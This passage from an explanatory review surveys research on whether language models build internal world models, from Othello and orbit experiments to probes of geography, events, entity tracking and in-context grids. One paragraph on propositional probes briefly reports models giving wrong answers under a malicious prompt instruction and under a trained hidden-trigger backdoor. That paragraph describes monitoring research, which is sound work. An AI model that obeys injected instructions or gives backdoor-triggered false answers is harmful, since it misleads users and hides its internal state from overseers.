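The Othello scores are also hard to reconcile with another result in the study, which compares fine-tuning a transformer trained on Othello games with fine-tuning one with random initial weights.

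| Othello transformer before fine-tuning | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75.4% |
| Trained on games | 0.70 | 0.62 | 95.6% |

Judged by the two scores, training on games didn't help the network and did some harm. But it greatly improved the network's ability to learn which colour has more discs, a task that depends on the entire board. The network must therefore have learned something useful about the board that the scores don't measure, as the earlier experiments that read and edited Othello boards suggest.

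The random labels may partly explain this result. They give unrelated labels to two boards that differ by one disc, whereas a network with a good representation of the board might reasonably predict similar labels for similar boards, which would lower its D-IB. Vafa and colleagues instead stress that networks with better combined scores also tended to do better on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

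### What fine-tuning can miss

*Harvard and MIT Study*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, took the changing force laws in the orbit experiment to mean that AI models are "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models, though it also noted that the network was about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa was more careful, explaining in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the question was whether models have progressed from making predictions to forming world models so far, not whether they can.

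The experiment does not establish even that this one network lacks a world model. That conclusion rests on two doubtful assumptions: that fine-tuning would have used a model of gravity if the network had one, and that only Newton's law would count as an adequate model of an orbit.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested the first by repeating the orbit experiment and comparing the network before and after fine-tuning. With the weights frozen, a linear probe on a later layer predicted force with a correlation of 0.91 on fifty sets of unfamiliar systems, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input. After they fine-tuned the whole network on force, its force predictions had a correlation of 0.05.

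They found that fine-tuning had changed the later layers most and weakened those layers' encoding of speed and distance, but left the encoding of mass intact. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, so some of the damage may come from the narrow data rather than from fine-tuning itself. When they updated only the last layer, the correlation was 0.65.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can hide what a network holds, but weaker evidence that the network had found Newton's law. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation in force. The formula that symbolic regression extracted from the probe contained a 1/r² term plus a leftover term in distance and mass, but not the product of the masses. A probe on an untrained network would also be a useful control. Internò and colleagues report no edits either, so we don't know whether the network uses force to predict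 orbits.

A simpler case shows the same gap between forming a map and extending it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training text identified each city only by a number and never gave its coordinates, but the network's activations formed a recognisable map of the world.

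Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. After fine-tuning on questions about angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on questions about distances, it could use them only for distances. The network started with the same map in both cases, so its failure to generalise from distances can't mean it had no map.

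The fine-tuning test still matters. Vafa and colleagues chose it because people use such models for new tasks, and a law that a network cannot apply to a new task is of little use to those people.

### An ellipse instead of a force

The second assumption also fails. When planets orbit one star and don't pull on each other, a network can predict every position from each planet's ellipse and a rule for where the planet is on it at any time. Vafa and colleagues generated their orbits with such a rule, by solving Kepler's equation. The training task therefore doesn't reward a network for also computing forces.

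In *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues set out to explain why the forces had not appeared and to change the training until they did. They first blamed the tokens. Like the squares in Othello-GPT, the 7,000 bins start with random vectors, so the network has to learn which ones are neighbours. In the released network, a linear probe recovered coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters, and without accurate distances a network can't compute 1/r².

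On a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave, they measured how this error depends on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, keeping the same quality with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. Using fewer bins reduces the data needed but makes the positions coarser.

They therefore dropped the tokens and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet would fall into the sun or fly away. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the best settings for each method, the version without tokens was more accurate at every amount of data they tried.

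The network's internal representation still didn't fully match Newton's description. Linear probes recovered the size and shape of the ellipse from the network's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). Its context held 100 positions, enough to fit an ellipse to the past positions and extend it.

The last change was to let the network see only two positions. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

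r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM r_t Δt² / |r_t|³

where M is the mass of the star. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network that sees only r_t and r_{t−1} therefore has a good reason to compute something like that last term. With this change, the R² for force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a switch from a Keplerian to a Newtonian world model. The figures suggest a change of emphasis, since each network also represents the other description fairly well. These results come only from probes, in a simulation where every star has the same mass, and the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning test. The Newtonian network did not predict orbits better than the Keplerian one. Longer contexts gave more accurate orbits, so training a network only to predict orbits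 would tend to favor the ellipse.

Still, these results make it hard to attribute the missing law to transformers in general, because a transformer represented force almost perfectly once the researchers had changed the inputs and shortened the context. They did not show that a transformer would find Newton's description unaided, since they chose a context of two positions knowing that Newton's equation needs no more. This hint was much smaller than the one in a 2023 study, which recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

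The later conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* makes the stronger claim that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without such built-in assumptions. The result from Internò and colleagues counts against so strong a claim, because they could read an approximate force from a frozen network with no such changes. The two findings are compatible if later layers repair some of the disorder in the token vectors.

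Another way to favour Newton's description is to train on more varied tasks. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Liu compares the network to a person who can catch a ball without knowing any physics, and argues that several world models may serve equally well when there is only one task. Park's city experiments are consistent with this. Networks each trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently, while networks trained on two or three tasks arranged them much more alike, even when they had no task in common. For orbits, Liu suggests adding chaotic systems, in which bodies pull on one another so strongly that no ellipse fits their paths. A network that also had to predict these paths could no longer rely on Kepler's shortcut.

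## Do models trained on ordinary text represent the real world?

Researchers could calculate the true state behind every training text for Othello, the Manhattan taxi rides and the simulated solar systems. Nobody has a complete record of the states behind the books, articles and web pages that chatbots learn from, so researchers test models on a part of the world with known answers, such as the locations of cities.

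Ordinary text also describes the world directly, whereas an Othello game record doesn't list which discs are black. An encyclopedia article may give a city's coordinates, and many other texts mention the city alongside its neighbours. A network trained on such text could store separate facts about each city, or learn which words tend to appear near its name, without having anything like a map.

### Places and dates in Llama-2

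In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a literal map from Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" through each model and saved the residual stream at the last token. They then trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places, or the dates of people and works, and tested the probes on other names. The table gives the probes' R² scores.

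| What the probe predicted | Names | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books, 1950–2020 | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of New York Times headlines, 2010–2020 | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

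Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear probes, so most of the information that the probes could read was encoded linearly. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that the models compute this information whenever they read a familiar name.

Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out how a probe could succeed without a map. Suppose the activations contain a separate signal for each country, equal to 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A probe could then compute

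longitude = 2 × (in France) + 138 × (in Japan) + …

The probe would have learned the longitudes from its own training labels, while the network had only a list of countries.

To test whether the network held only an unrelated signal for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2 70B, the error was 0.071 for places in countries included in the probe's training and 0.164 for places in countries left out. Unrelated country signals would give a probe no way to locate a left-out country, so the network must have represented something more. The probes tended to place a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark concede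 that signals for larger regions could produce the same result. When they left out whole centuries of historical figures, the error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

### How much geography is in word statistics?

The strongest objection is that statistics about which words occur together in text already contain a rough map. Nearby places share languages, weather and institutions, and writers often mention them together. In 2009, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from these statistics. Louwerse later reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth.

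In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested the objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide places and historical figures. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. He averaged the vectors for the words in each name, so no network processed the name as a whole. Linear probes on these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with 0.42 to 0.57.

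Some of this information comes from words associated with particular regions. In the vectors, names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", while names of places further west were closer to words such as "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities. A probe can combine many such clues to estimate longitude, even though none of these words gives a longitude.

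Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article. The next table compares the results on names that have an article vector. It includes results for Pythia, another open model.

| Source of the numbers | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, people |
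|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Barenholtz says the article vectors match Pythia at predicting coordinates. They do by R², but Pythia's median error is half theirs. R² gives extra weight to very large errors, so it can hide a difference in accuracy for typical places. The article vectors also have an advantage, because they already identify the right place or person, while a language model has to infer this from the name.

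His comparison with country labels is stronger evidence against a detailed map. Guessing that every place is at the average position of places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. A high R² on worldwide places therefore doesn't require information about where a place is within its country. Within countries, the Llama-2 probe's predictions had correlations of only 0.35 with latitude and 0.23 with longitude, though GloVe's were close to zero.

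Other results suggest that Llama-2 does represent some geography within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything in its activations that a linear method could predict from the country, a new probe ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. Gurnee and Tegmark's data on places in the United States, which Barenholtz did not analyse, also suggest this. These places all share a country label, so that label cannot explain why their probes reached an R² of 0.80 or more. Labels for individual states might still explain much of that score, and testing static vectors on the same places would be a useful check.

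Barenholtz also left out whole continents when training the probes. With every source of numbers, the probes then did worse than always guessing the average. For Llama-2, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were left out, the median error in longitude was about 150 degrees. If Llama-2 represented longitude along one straight line for the whole world, its probe should have done better.

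Longitude wraps around the Earth, however, so a straight line may be the wrong shape to look for. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) raises this possibility and examines whether models represent longitude as a loop. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curves and surfaces, instead of straight directions, to Llama-2 7B's activations for American places and for songs, books and films.

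Barenholtz shows that a much simpler kind of learning can account for a large part of the probes' success. That doesn't mean the network has no map, since a network trained only on text has to learn geography from word statistics. Static vectors also don't show that the information was already in the model's input, which is the concern behind the "learned" condition for world models. The input is only a name, and the vectors were learned from a large body of text.

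### Colour, pain and emotion

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had found a similar pattern in colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They studied BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three early models that learned from text alone but not by predicting the next word. They compared each model's vectors for 18 common colour terms with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people.

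When the colour terms appeared in matched sentences, the similarities between BERT's representations of colours had a rank correlation of up to 0.24 with the similarities people see. Static vectors from a method called fastText reached 0.23, and the best simple co-occurrence counts reached 0.17. The correlations disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A model can evidently learn something about how colours look from text alone. Abdou and colleagues say that language models capture this structure markedly better than simple methods do, but BERT scored only slightly higher than fastText on this test.

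Barenholtz applied the same check to more recent claims about larger models. In 2026, researchers reported that a direction in the activations of 25 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, separates descriptions of pain from other sentences. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that a random pain sentence ranks above a random control. The models scored 0.91 to 1.00, and averaged static vectors scored 0.85 to 0.88. Static vectors also did well at identifying emotions in stories that never name them, a test modelled on a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But both original studies report that editing the activations changed the models' behaviour, and Barenholtz's comparison doesn't address that evidence.

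### Does Llama-2 use its map?

One way to tell whether a model represents a map or only word associations is to test it on places where the two would give different locations. Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, for instance, is a French territory off the coast of Newfoundland, so its language and institutions suggest Europe even though it is next to Canada. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind.

Researchers could test more directly whether the model uses the longitude direction as a coordinate by shifting a city's activations along it and then asking the model for the city's time zone, distance from London and nearest ocean. If it does, all three answers should change to match the new longitude.

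Gurnee and Tegmark's own interventions were much narrower. They looked for neurons, the units inside an MLP, whose weights resembled the directions their probes had found. One neuron in Llama-2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They held this neuron at different values while the model completed prompts about a work that ended in "was written in 19". Changing the value changed the predicted decade for all three works they show.

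They also switched off four neurons, one at a time, and recorded where the model's errors grew most. Without one "space neuron", the probability the model gave to "Europe" in a sentence about Mount Etna fell to about a seventh of its earlier value. The results for the "time neuron" were less clear. Of the ten passages where errors grew most without it, only two involved a year, and most of the others involved titles.

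Gurnee and Tegmark call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. The decade experiment supports this for dates. But they did not edit the latitude and longitude directions, so their study cannot show that Llama-2 uses coordinates to answer questions about places. Overall, they conclude more modestly that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

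### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

A fuller world model would also represent what can happen in the world. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study led from Brown University and presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in April 2026. They used sentences about four kinds of events: commonplace (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) and nonsensical (with yesterday).

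The researchers tested eleven open models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, including versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. For each pair of categories, such as improbable and impossible, they took closely matched sentences and computed the direction between the two categories' average activations at the final full stop. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activations lay further along that direction.

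In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions also worked on sentences from other datasets, including ones about biologically impossible events, such as being born with wings. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports about 85% accuracy in telling improbable events from impossible ones. Guessing would get 50%, because the test is to match the two sentences in a pair to two categories.

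The directions often did better than the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues had found in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* that models can rate an impossible event, such as a brake giving a car a parking ticket, as more likely than a merely improbable one. Brakes are closely associated with cars, and such associations affect a sentence's probability even when the event is impossible. Lepori and colleagues' directions reliably distinguished the impossible event from the improbable one in such pairs.

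They also separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words and so would have identical averaged static vectors. This rules out the simplest version of the co-occurrence objection for the distinction between commonplace and nonsensical events. There was no such test for the harder distinction between improbable and impossible events. Those sentences used different words, such as "snow" and "fire", so some of the 85% could come from the words each usually appears with.

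Lepori and colleagues then tested whether the directions reflect disagreement among people. They measured where each sentence fell along three of the directions, and used a small statistical model to predict from those positions how many people would put the sentence in each category. The table shows some of the predictions based on Gemma 2 9B for people who were asked whether an event was possible.

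| Event | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| Stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| Stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

In Brown University's article, Lepori says that when people were evenly split, "the models were assigning roughly 50% probability as well". The added statistical model, not the language model itself, produced these probabilities, and the researchers had fitted it to people's answers about other sentences. The result therefore shows that the language model's activations contain information that predicts human disagreement.

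### Knowledge of causes or of human judgements?

Lepori also told Brown University that language models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The study better supports the narrower claim that the models represent differences people notice between kinds of events. A model could learn which events writers treat as absurd without representing how heat would affect a drink.

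The direction separating improbable from impossible events is especially hard to interpret because a sentence's position along it was related to how likely people thought the event was, how easily they could picture it, and whether the sentence was grammatical or made sense. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing sentences that break different physical laws in a controlled way. Researchers could also change the circumstances. For example, baking a cake in a freezer is normally impossible, but it becomes possible in a story where someone has rebuilt the freezer as an oven. A model that represents why the event is normally impossible should process the same sentence differently when it follows that story.

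Lepori and colleagues edited activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by adding the directions while the models completed 30 sentence openings. After "Someone fed the child with a", Gemma produced "spoon" without an edit, "video game" and "snake" with the direction for impossible events, and "smile" with the direction for nonsense. Some edits failed. For example, the direction for impossible events also made Gemma suggest measuring furniture with a laser, which is possible.

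Lepori and colleagues measured success mainly by how low a probability the unedited model assigned to the new words. This probability was lower for impossible edits than for improbable ones, and lowest for nonsensical edits. But they did not compare their edits with random ones of the same size, which might also have produced unlikely words. They call this evidence preliminary.

### Building a layout from local descriptions

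All these experiments concern places and events that a model had many chances to learn about in training. A model might also work out a layout from a description it has never seen, by combining statements about neighbouring places. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as contested whether models do this or merely retrieve memorised word associations.

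Recent work on larger models suggests a possibility between these two. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave eleven open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, two stated relationships among three people or things, such as who is whose mother or who is older. Models above about 10 billion parameters could work out relationships the text had not stated, even when the names were random three-letter strings, so memorised associations with the names can't explain the result. But edits to the models' internal states indicated that the models mostly stored the separate links and combined them when a question required it, instead of placing everything in one coordinate system.

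A map is of little use for tracking three items and two links, and most of these examples did not describe physical space. A long set of directions around a town might produce a different result.

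## Do language models keep track of the situation they are reading about?

The relationships in Qin and colleagues' puzzles stay fixed, but in most stories things move. Take this one:

Ana puts a key in the blue box, where she notices a coin. She moves the key to the red box. Then she moves the coin to the green box.

| After | Key | Coin | Contents of the blue box |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | Blue box | Blue box | Key and coin |
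| Second sentence | Red box | Blue box | Coin |
| Third sentence | Red box | Green box | Nothing |

Following people or objects through changes like these is called entity tracking. A reader who does this knows, without being told, that the blue box ends up empty.

A language model could also place the key and the coin correctly with a simpler rule, "name the last box that anyone moved the object into". That rule isn't enough to work out what is left in the blue box, so how much a correct answer proves depends on the question.

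### From beakers to boxes

Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas published the first probing evidence in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021). They studied BART and T5, two transformers in which one part of the network processes a text and another generates the output. The texts described pouring and mixing liquids in beakers or came from a text adventure game. Using linear probes on the models' internal representations, the researchers could identify the state of an object at the end of a text, such as whether a beaker was now empty. When they edited these representations, the models' continuations tended to change to fit the edited state.

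In a 2023 paper, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster argued that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases. For instance, a probe tested mainly on objects that nobody has moved can score well even if the model doesn't track changes. Their own test listed the contents of numbered boxes and then gave instructions such as "Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4". Models trained only on ordinary text failed it, even with 175 billion parameters. The first model to pass was GPT-3.5, whose training had included a lot of computer code.

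### Small models compared with people

Drożdż and Heilbron suspected that tests with numbered boxes are more like logic puzzles than like reading. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (August 2026), they reported a test that uses short, natural stories in which someone tidies a room, moving things such as postcards and scarves between a box, a bag, a basket and a drawer. The easiest stories have one object in one place, and the hardest have four objects in four places.

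The researchers tested whether each reader could name the object's final location and whether it could choose between two continuations, such as "Later, Emma picked up the wallet from the box" and "Later, Emma picked up the wallet from the bag", each followed by a further move. For models, they compared the probabilities of the two continuations. Guessing between the two would be right 50% of the time.

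Forty-eight people had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. After anyone who scored below 50% on a task was excluded, the rest averaged 75.3% at naming the location and 79.3% at choosing the continuation. Their accuracy at naming the location fell from 87.2% for the easiest stories to 65.0% for the hardest ones they read.

The Pythia models' accuracy at choosing between continuations rose steadily with size, from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The 410-million-parameter version already matched people. In OLMo 2, another open family, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%. Training it to follow instructions lowered that score to 78.0%, but the same training greatly improved the larger models' ability to name the location, which reached 93.5% at 32 billion parameters. Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were almost perfect even on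 the hardest stories.

The models did about as well when the researchers replaced the objects' names with invented words such as "pothlard" or unlikely ones such as "volcano" and "justice", so the models weren't relying on which objects people usually keep in drawers.

These results are evidence against the claim that entity tracking requires a very large model trained on code, although both Pythia and OLMo 2 had seen some code. They are weaker evidence that small models keep track of the whole room. A model could answer every published example question using only the last container the object went into. In some examples, the wrong continuation takes the object out of a container the story never mentioned, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring words that had already appeared. The comparison with people was also uneven, because people apparently answered from memory, while a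 transformer can look back at every word of the story. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that output alone can't show how the models do the task.

### Reading who has which property

A probe of a model's activations might detect a key, a coin, a red box and a green box without showing which object is in which box. Researchers also need this information, called binding, to read the situation from the activations.

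*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), by Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt, introduces a way to read a model's internal representation of the situation a text describes. When the model reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the method produces statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

It works in two stages. First, ordinary probes identify the names and properties that the activations at each token represent. The method then compares those activations within a binding subspace, a small set of directions along which things that belong together have similar values. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subspace has two dimensions and contains

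Greg (1, 0), Laura (0, 1), nurse (0.9, 0.1), physicist (0.2, 0.8)

The method measures similarity by multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. "Nurse" has a similarity of 0.9 with Greg and 0.1 with Laura, so the method assigns that job to Greg. It assigns "physicist" to Laura because the similarity is 0.8 with her and 0.2 with Greg.

Feng and colleagues developed the probes on simple template sentences, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared in short stories or in Spanish. The probes can only identify properties from a fixed list. The facts also don't change during the text, so these results don't show that a model updates its representation of the situation after a move.

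In three cases where the model answered wrongly, the statements read from its activations were more faithful to the text than its answers were. In the first, the prompt contained a malicious instruction. In the second, the researchers had trained the model to give false answers in response to a hidden trigger. In the third, gender stereotypes distorted its answers about people's jobs. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has misread the situation, because the error may arise between its internal state and its output.

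### A layout that models learn but don't use

A dispute that began in 2026 centres on the same gap. In an earlier study, Park, who also ran the experiments on cities, and several colleagues had assigned unrelated words to the points of a hidden grid. They gave language models a long list of words produced by a random walk on the grid, so each word was next to the previous one. As the list grew, the models' activations for words that were neighbours on the grid became more alike, until the activations reflected the grid's shape.

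One measure of this is normalised Dirichlet energy. If h_i stands for the activations for word i, it is

E = (sum of |h_i − h_j|² over neighbouring pairs) / (sum of |h_i − h_j|² over all pairs)

A lower E means a better match. Suppose the true order on a line is lime, fig, pear. If a network places them at 0, 1 and 2, the neighbouring pairs contribute 1 + 1 and all the pairs contribute 1 + 1 + 4, so E is 2/6, or about 0.33. If it instead puts fig at 2 and pear at 1, E rises to 5/6, or about 0.83.

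In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can use such a layout. They studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 13B, using grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

Their first task was to continue the walk with any neighbouring word. The models did this reliably when the list was part of their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the list was in the user's message, which put a few other tokens between it and the answer. Yet their activations reflected the layout at least as well in the second case.

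The second task followed the walk with examples of a hidden rule, such as pairing each word with the word two steps below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was about 40% on the 16-word grid and generally lower elsewhere. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75% on that grid, so an inability to learn the rule can't explain most of the failure. The activations also reflected the grid less clearly for words in the examples than for words in the walk.

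Lepori and colleagues conclude that such representations are "largely inert", meaning that researchers can read them but the model doesn't use them for the task. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it more directly by editing the representations.

They also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which can write out their reasoning before answering. These did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both models are now more than a year old.

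### Worked examples from other worlds

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues added complete worked examples to the prompt. Each had its own random walk and its own pairs of words illustrating "two steps to the right", followed by the correct answer to a test question. The words were all names of fruit, and their places on the grid changed from example to example, so a model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in all three main models, which were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. It also rose when the examples and the question used layouts of different shapes.

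The researchers then looked for a change inside the models. A probe could tell which fruits were neighbours about equally well with no worked examples and with 32, so the examples had not improved the models' map of the grid. But a probe trained on prompts with worked examples did poorly on prompts without them, because the examples had moved the map to different directions in the activations. With worked examples, the grid was also clearer in the activations for the words in the "two steps to the right" pairs, where Lepori and colleagues had found it degraded.

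To test whether the models used the map, the researchers removed the directions that encoded it, and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. If h is the activation for one fruit and h̄ is the average over all the fruits, each edit was

h ← h − P(h − h̄)

where P keeps only the part that lies along the map's directions. They retrained the probe and repeated the edit to remove what was left. The removal hurt the models' answers more, relative to the random edits, when the prompt contained worked examples. Matsutani and colleagues take this as evidence that the examples lead to greater, though still partial, use of the map.

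Their own controls show that much of the improvement in accuracy had another cause. The 16-word grid has only eight pairs of words that are two steps apart in the right direction. The prompt shows six of them and then asks about the first word of a seventh. That uses up thirteen words, so the answer must be one of the remaining three. A model that learns from the worked examples never to repeat a word can raise its chance of guessing right from 1 in 16 to 1 in 3 without forming a map of the grid.

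In one control, the researchers shuffled the walk in the question, which removed the information about neighbours but kept the words. The Qwen3 models were still nearly as accurate, so the layout can't have contributed much to their scores. Still, when these models chose one of the three remaining words, they were right more than a third of the time.

Newer closed models gave much clearer results. With 32 worked examples and almost no room to write out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy. Shuffling the walk clearly lowered its scores and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus.

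| | Lepori and colleagues | Matsutani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main open models | Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, 4 to 27 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 to 14 billion parameters |
| Worked examples | None in the main test | Up to 32, each with the words rearranged |
| Does the layout appear in the activations? | Yes | Yes, about equally well with any number of examples |
| Edits to the layout | None | Do more harm when there are worked examples |
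| Accuracy | Poor, about 40% at best on two-step rules | Rises with worked examples, largely through elimination |

The papers agree that when a prompt has no worked examples, models build a layout but mostly fail to use it. Lepori and colleagues also tried adding examples, without success, but Matsutani and colleagues point out that they used at most three and kept every word in the same place.

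The disagreement is mainly about how much difference worked examples make. "Largely inert" still seems a fair description of the small open models, because removing the layout information from the prompt hurt their performance so little. The best evidence that a model uses a newly learned layout comes from closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't read or edit. The editing experiment also has another possible explanation, because the removed directions may have carried other useful information about the fruits. The comparison with random directions doesn't rule this out.

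### Predicting what an action will do

The questions in the grid task are about a fixed layout. An agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions, also needs to predict how each action will change its surroundings. This is close to what LeCun means by a world model, except that the states and actions are described in words.

Researchers test this in text environments, simulated places that a program describes in writing. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives an example from ALFWorld, which simulates a household. An agent is in a room with cabinets, stove burners and a toaster, and its task is to put a knife on a side table. If its next action is "go to countertop 1", the model has to predict the description that the program will return.

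*From Word to World* (2025) measured how often models predict such descriptions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in ALFWorld when the prompt included a few examples. In SciWorld, which simulates science tasks, three examples raised its accuracy from 56.8% to 73.1%. Smaller open models fine-tuned on records of actions and their results did much better, reaching accuracies of about 99% in ALFWorld and 98% in SciWorld.

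In a simulated online shop, however, scores from prompting with examples levelled off in the mid-50s. Opening a cabinet in a household has fairly predictable results, but a search in a shop can return almost anything. Much of what the model must predict in the shop can't be worked out from the situation it has been tracking.

The results show that a fine-tuned language model can learn very accurately from text how a small, regular world changes. As with the taxi networks, though, high accuracy doesn't show whether the model keeps one consistent record of the house or has learned many rules about what each action usually produces.

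### The words a model is ready to say

All the probes so far look for facts that researchers chose in advance. In July 2026, Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic described a method without this restriction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It converts the activations at an intermediate layer into a ranked list of words that the model is ready to output, whether or not it does. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

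A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how a small change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token or later ones. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts, so that the result would reflect the model's general tendencies and not the effect of one particular text. If J is the average table for a layer and h is an activation there, the lens computes

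scores = W × norm(J × h)

where norm is a rescaling step, and W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring words are the ones that h tends to make the model say, now or later.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

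Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8", directly. This suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the number of legs, and it counts against the objection that the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer.

The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations made up of a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations but has a large effect on reasoning. In another test, the researchers built a direction for each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the part outside. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended on 61% of prompts, compared with 28% for the much larger outside part. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do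 with how the model reaches its answer.

### When the same information matters

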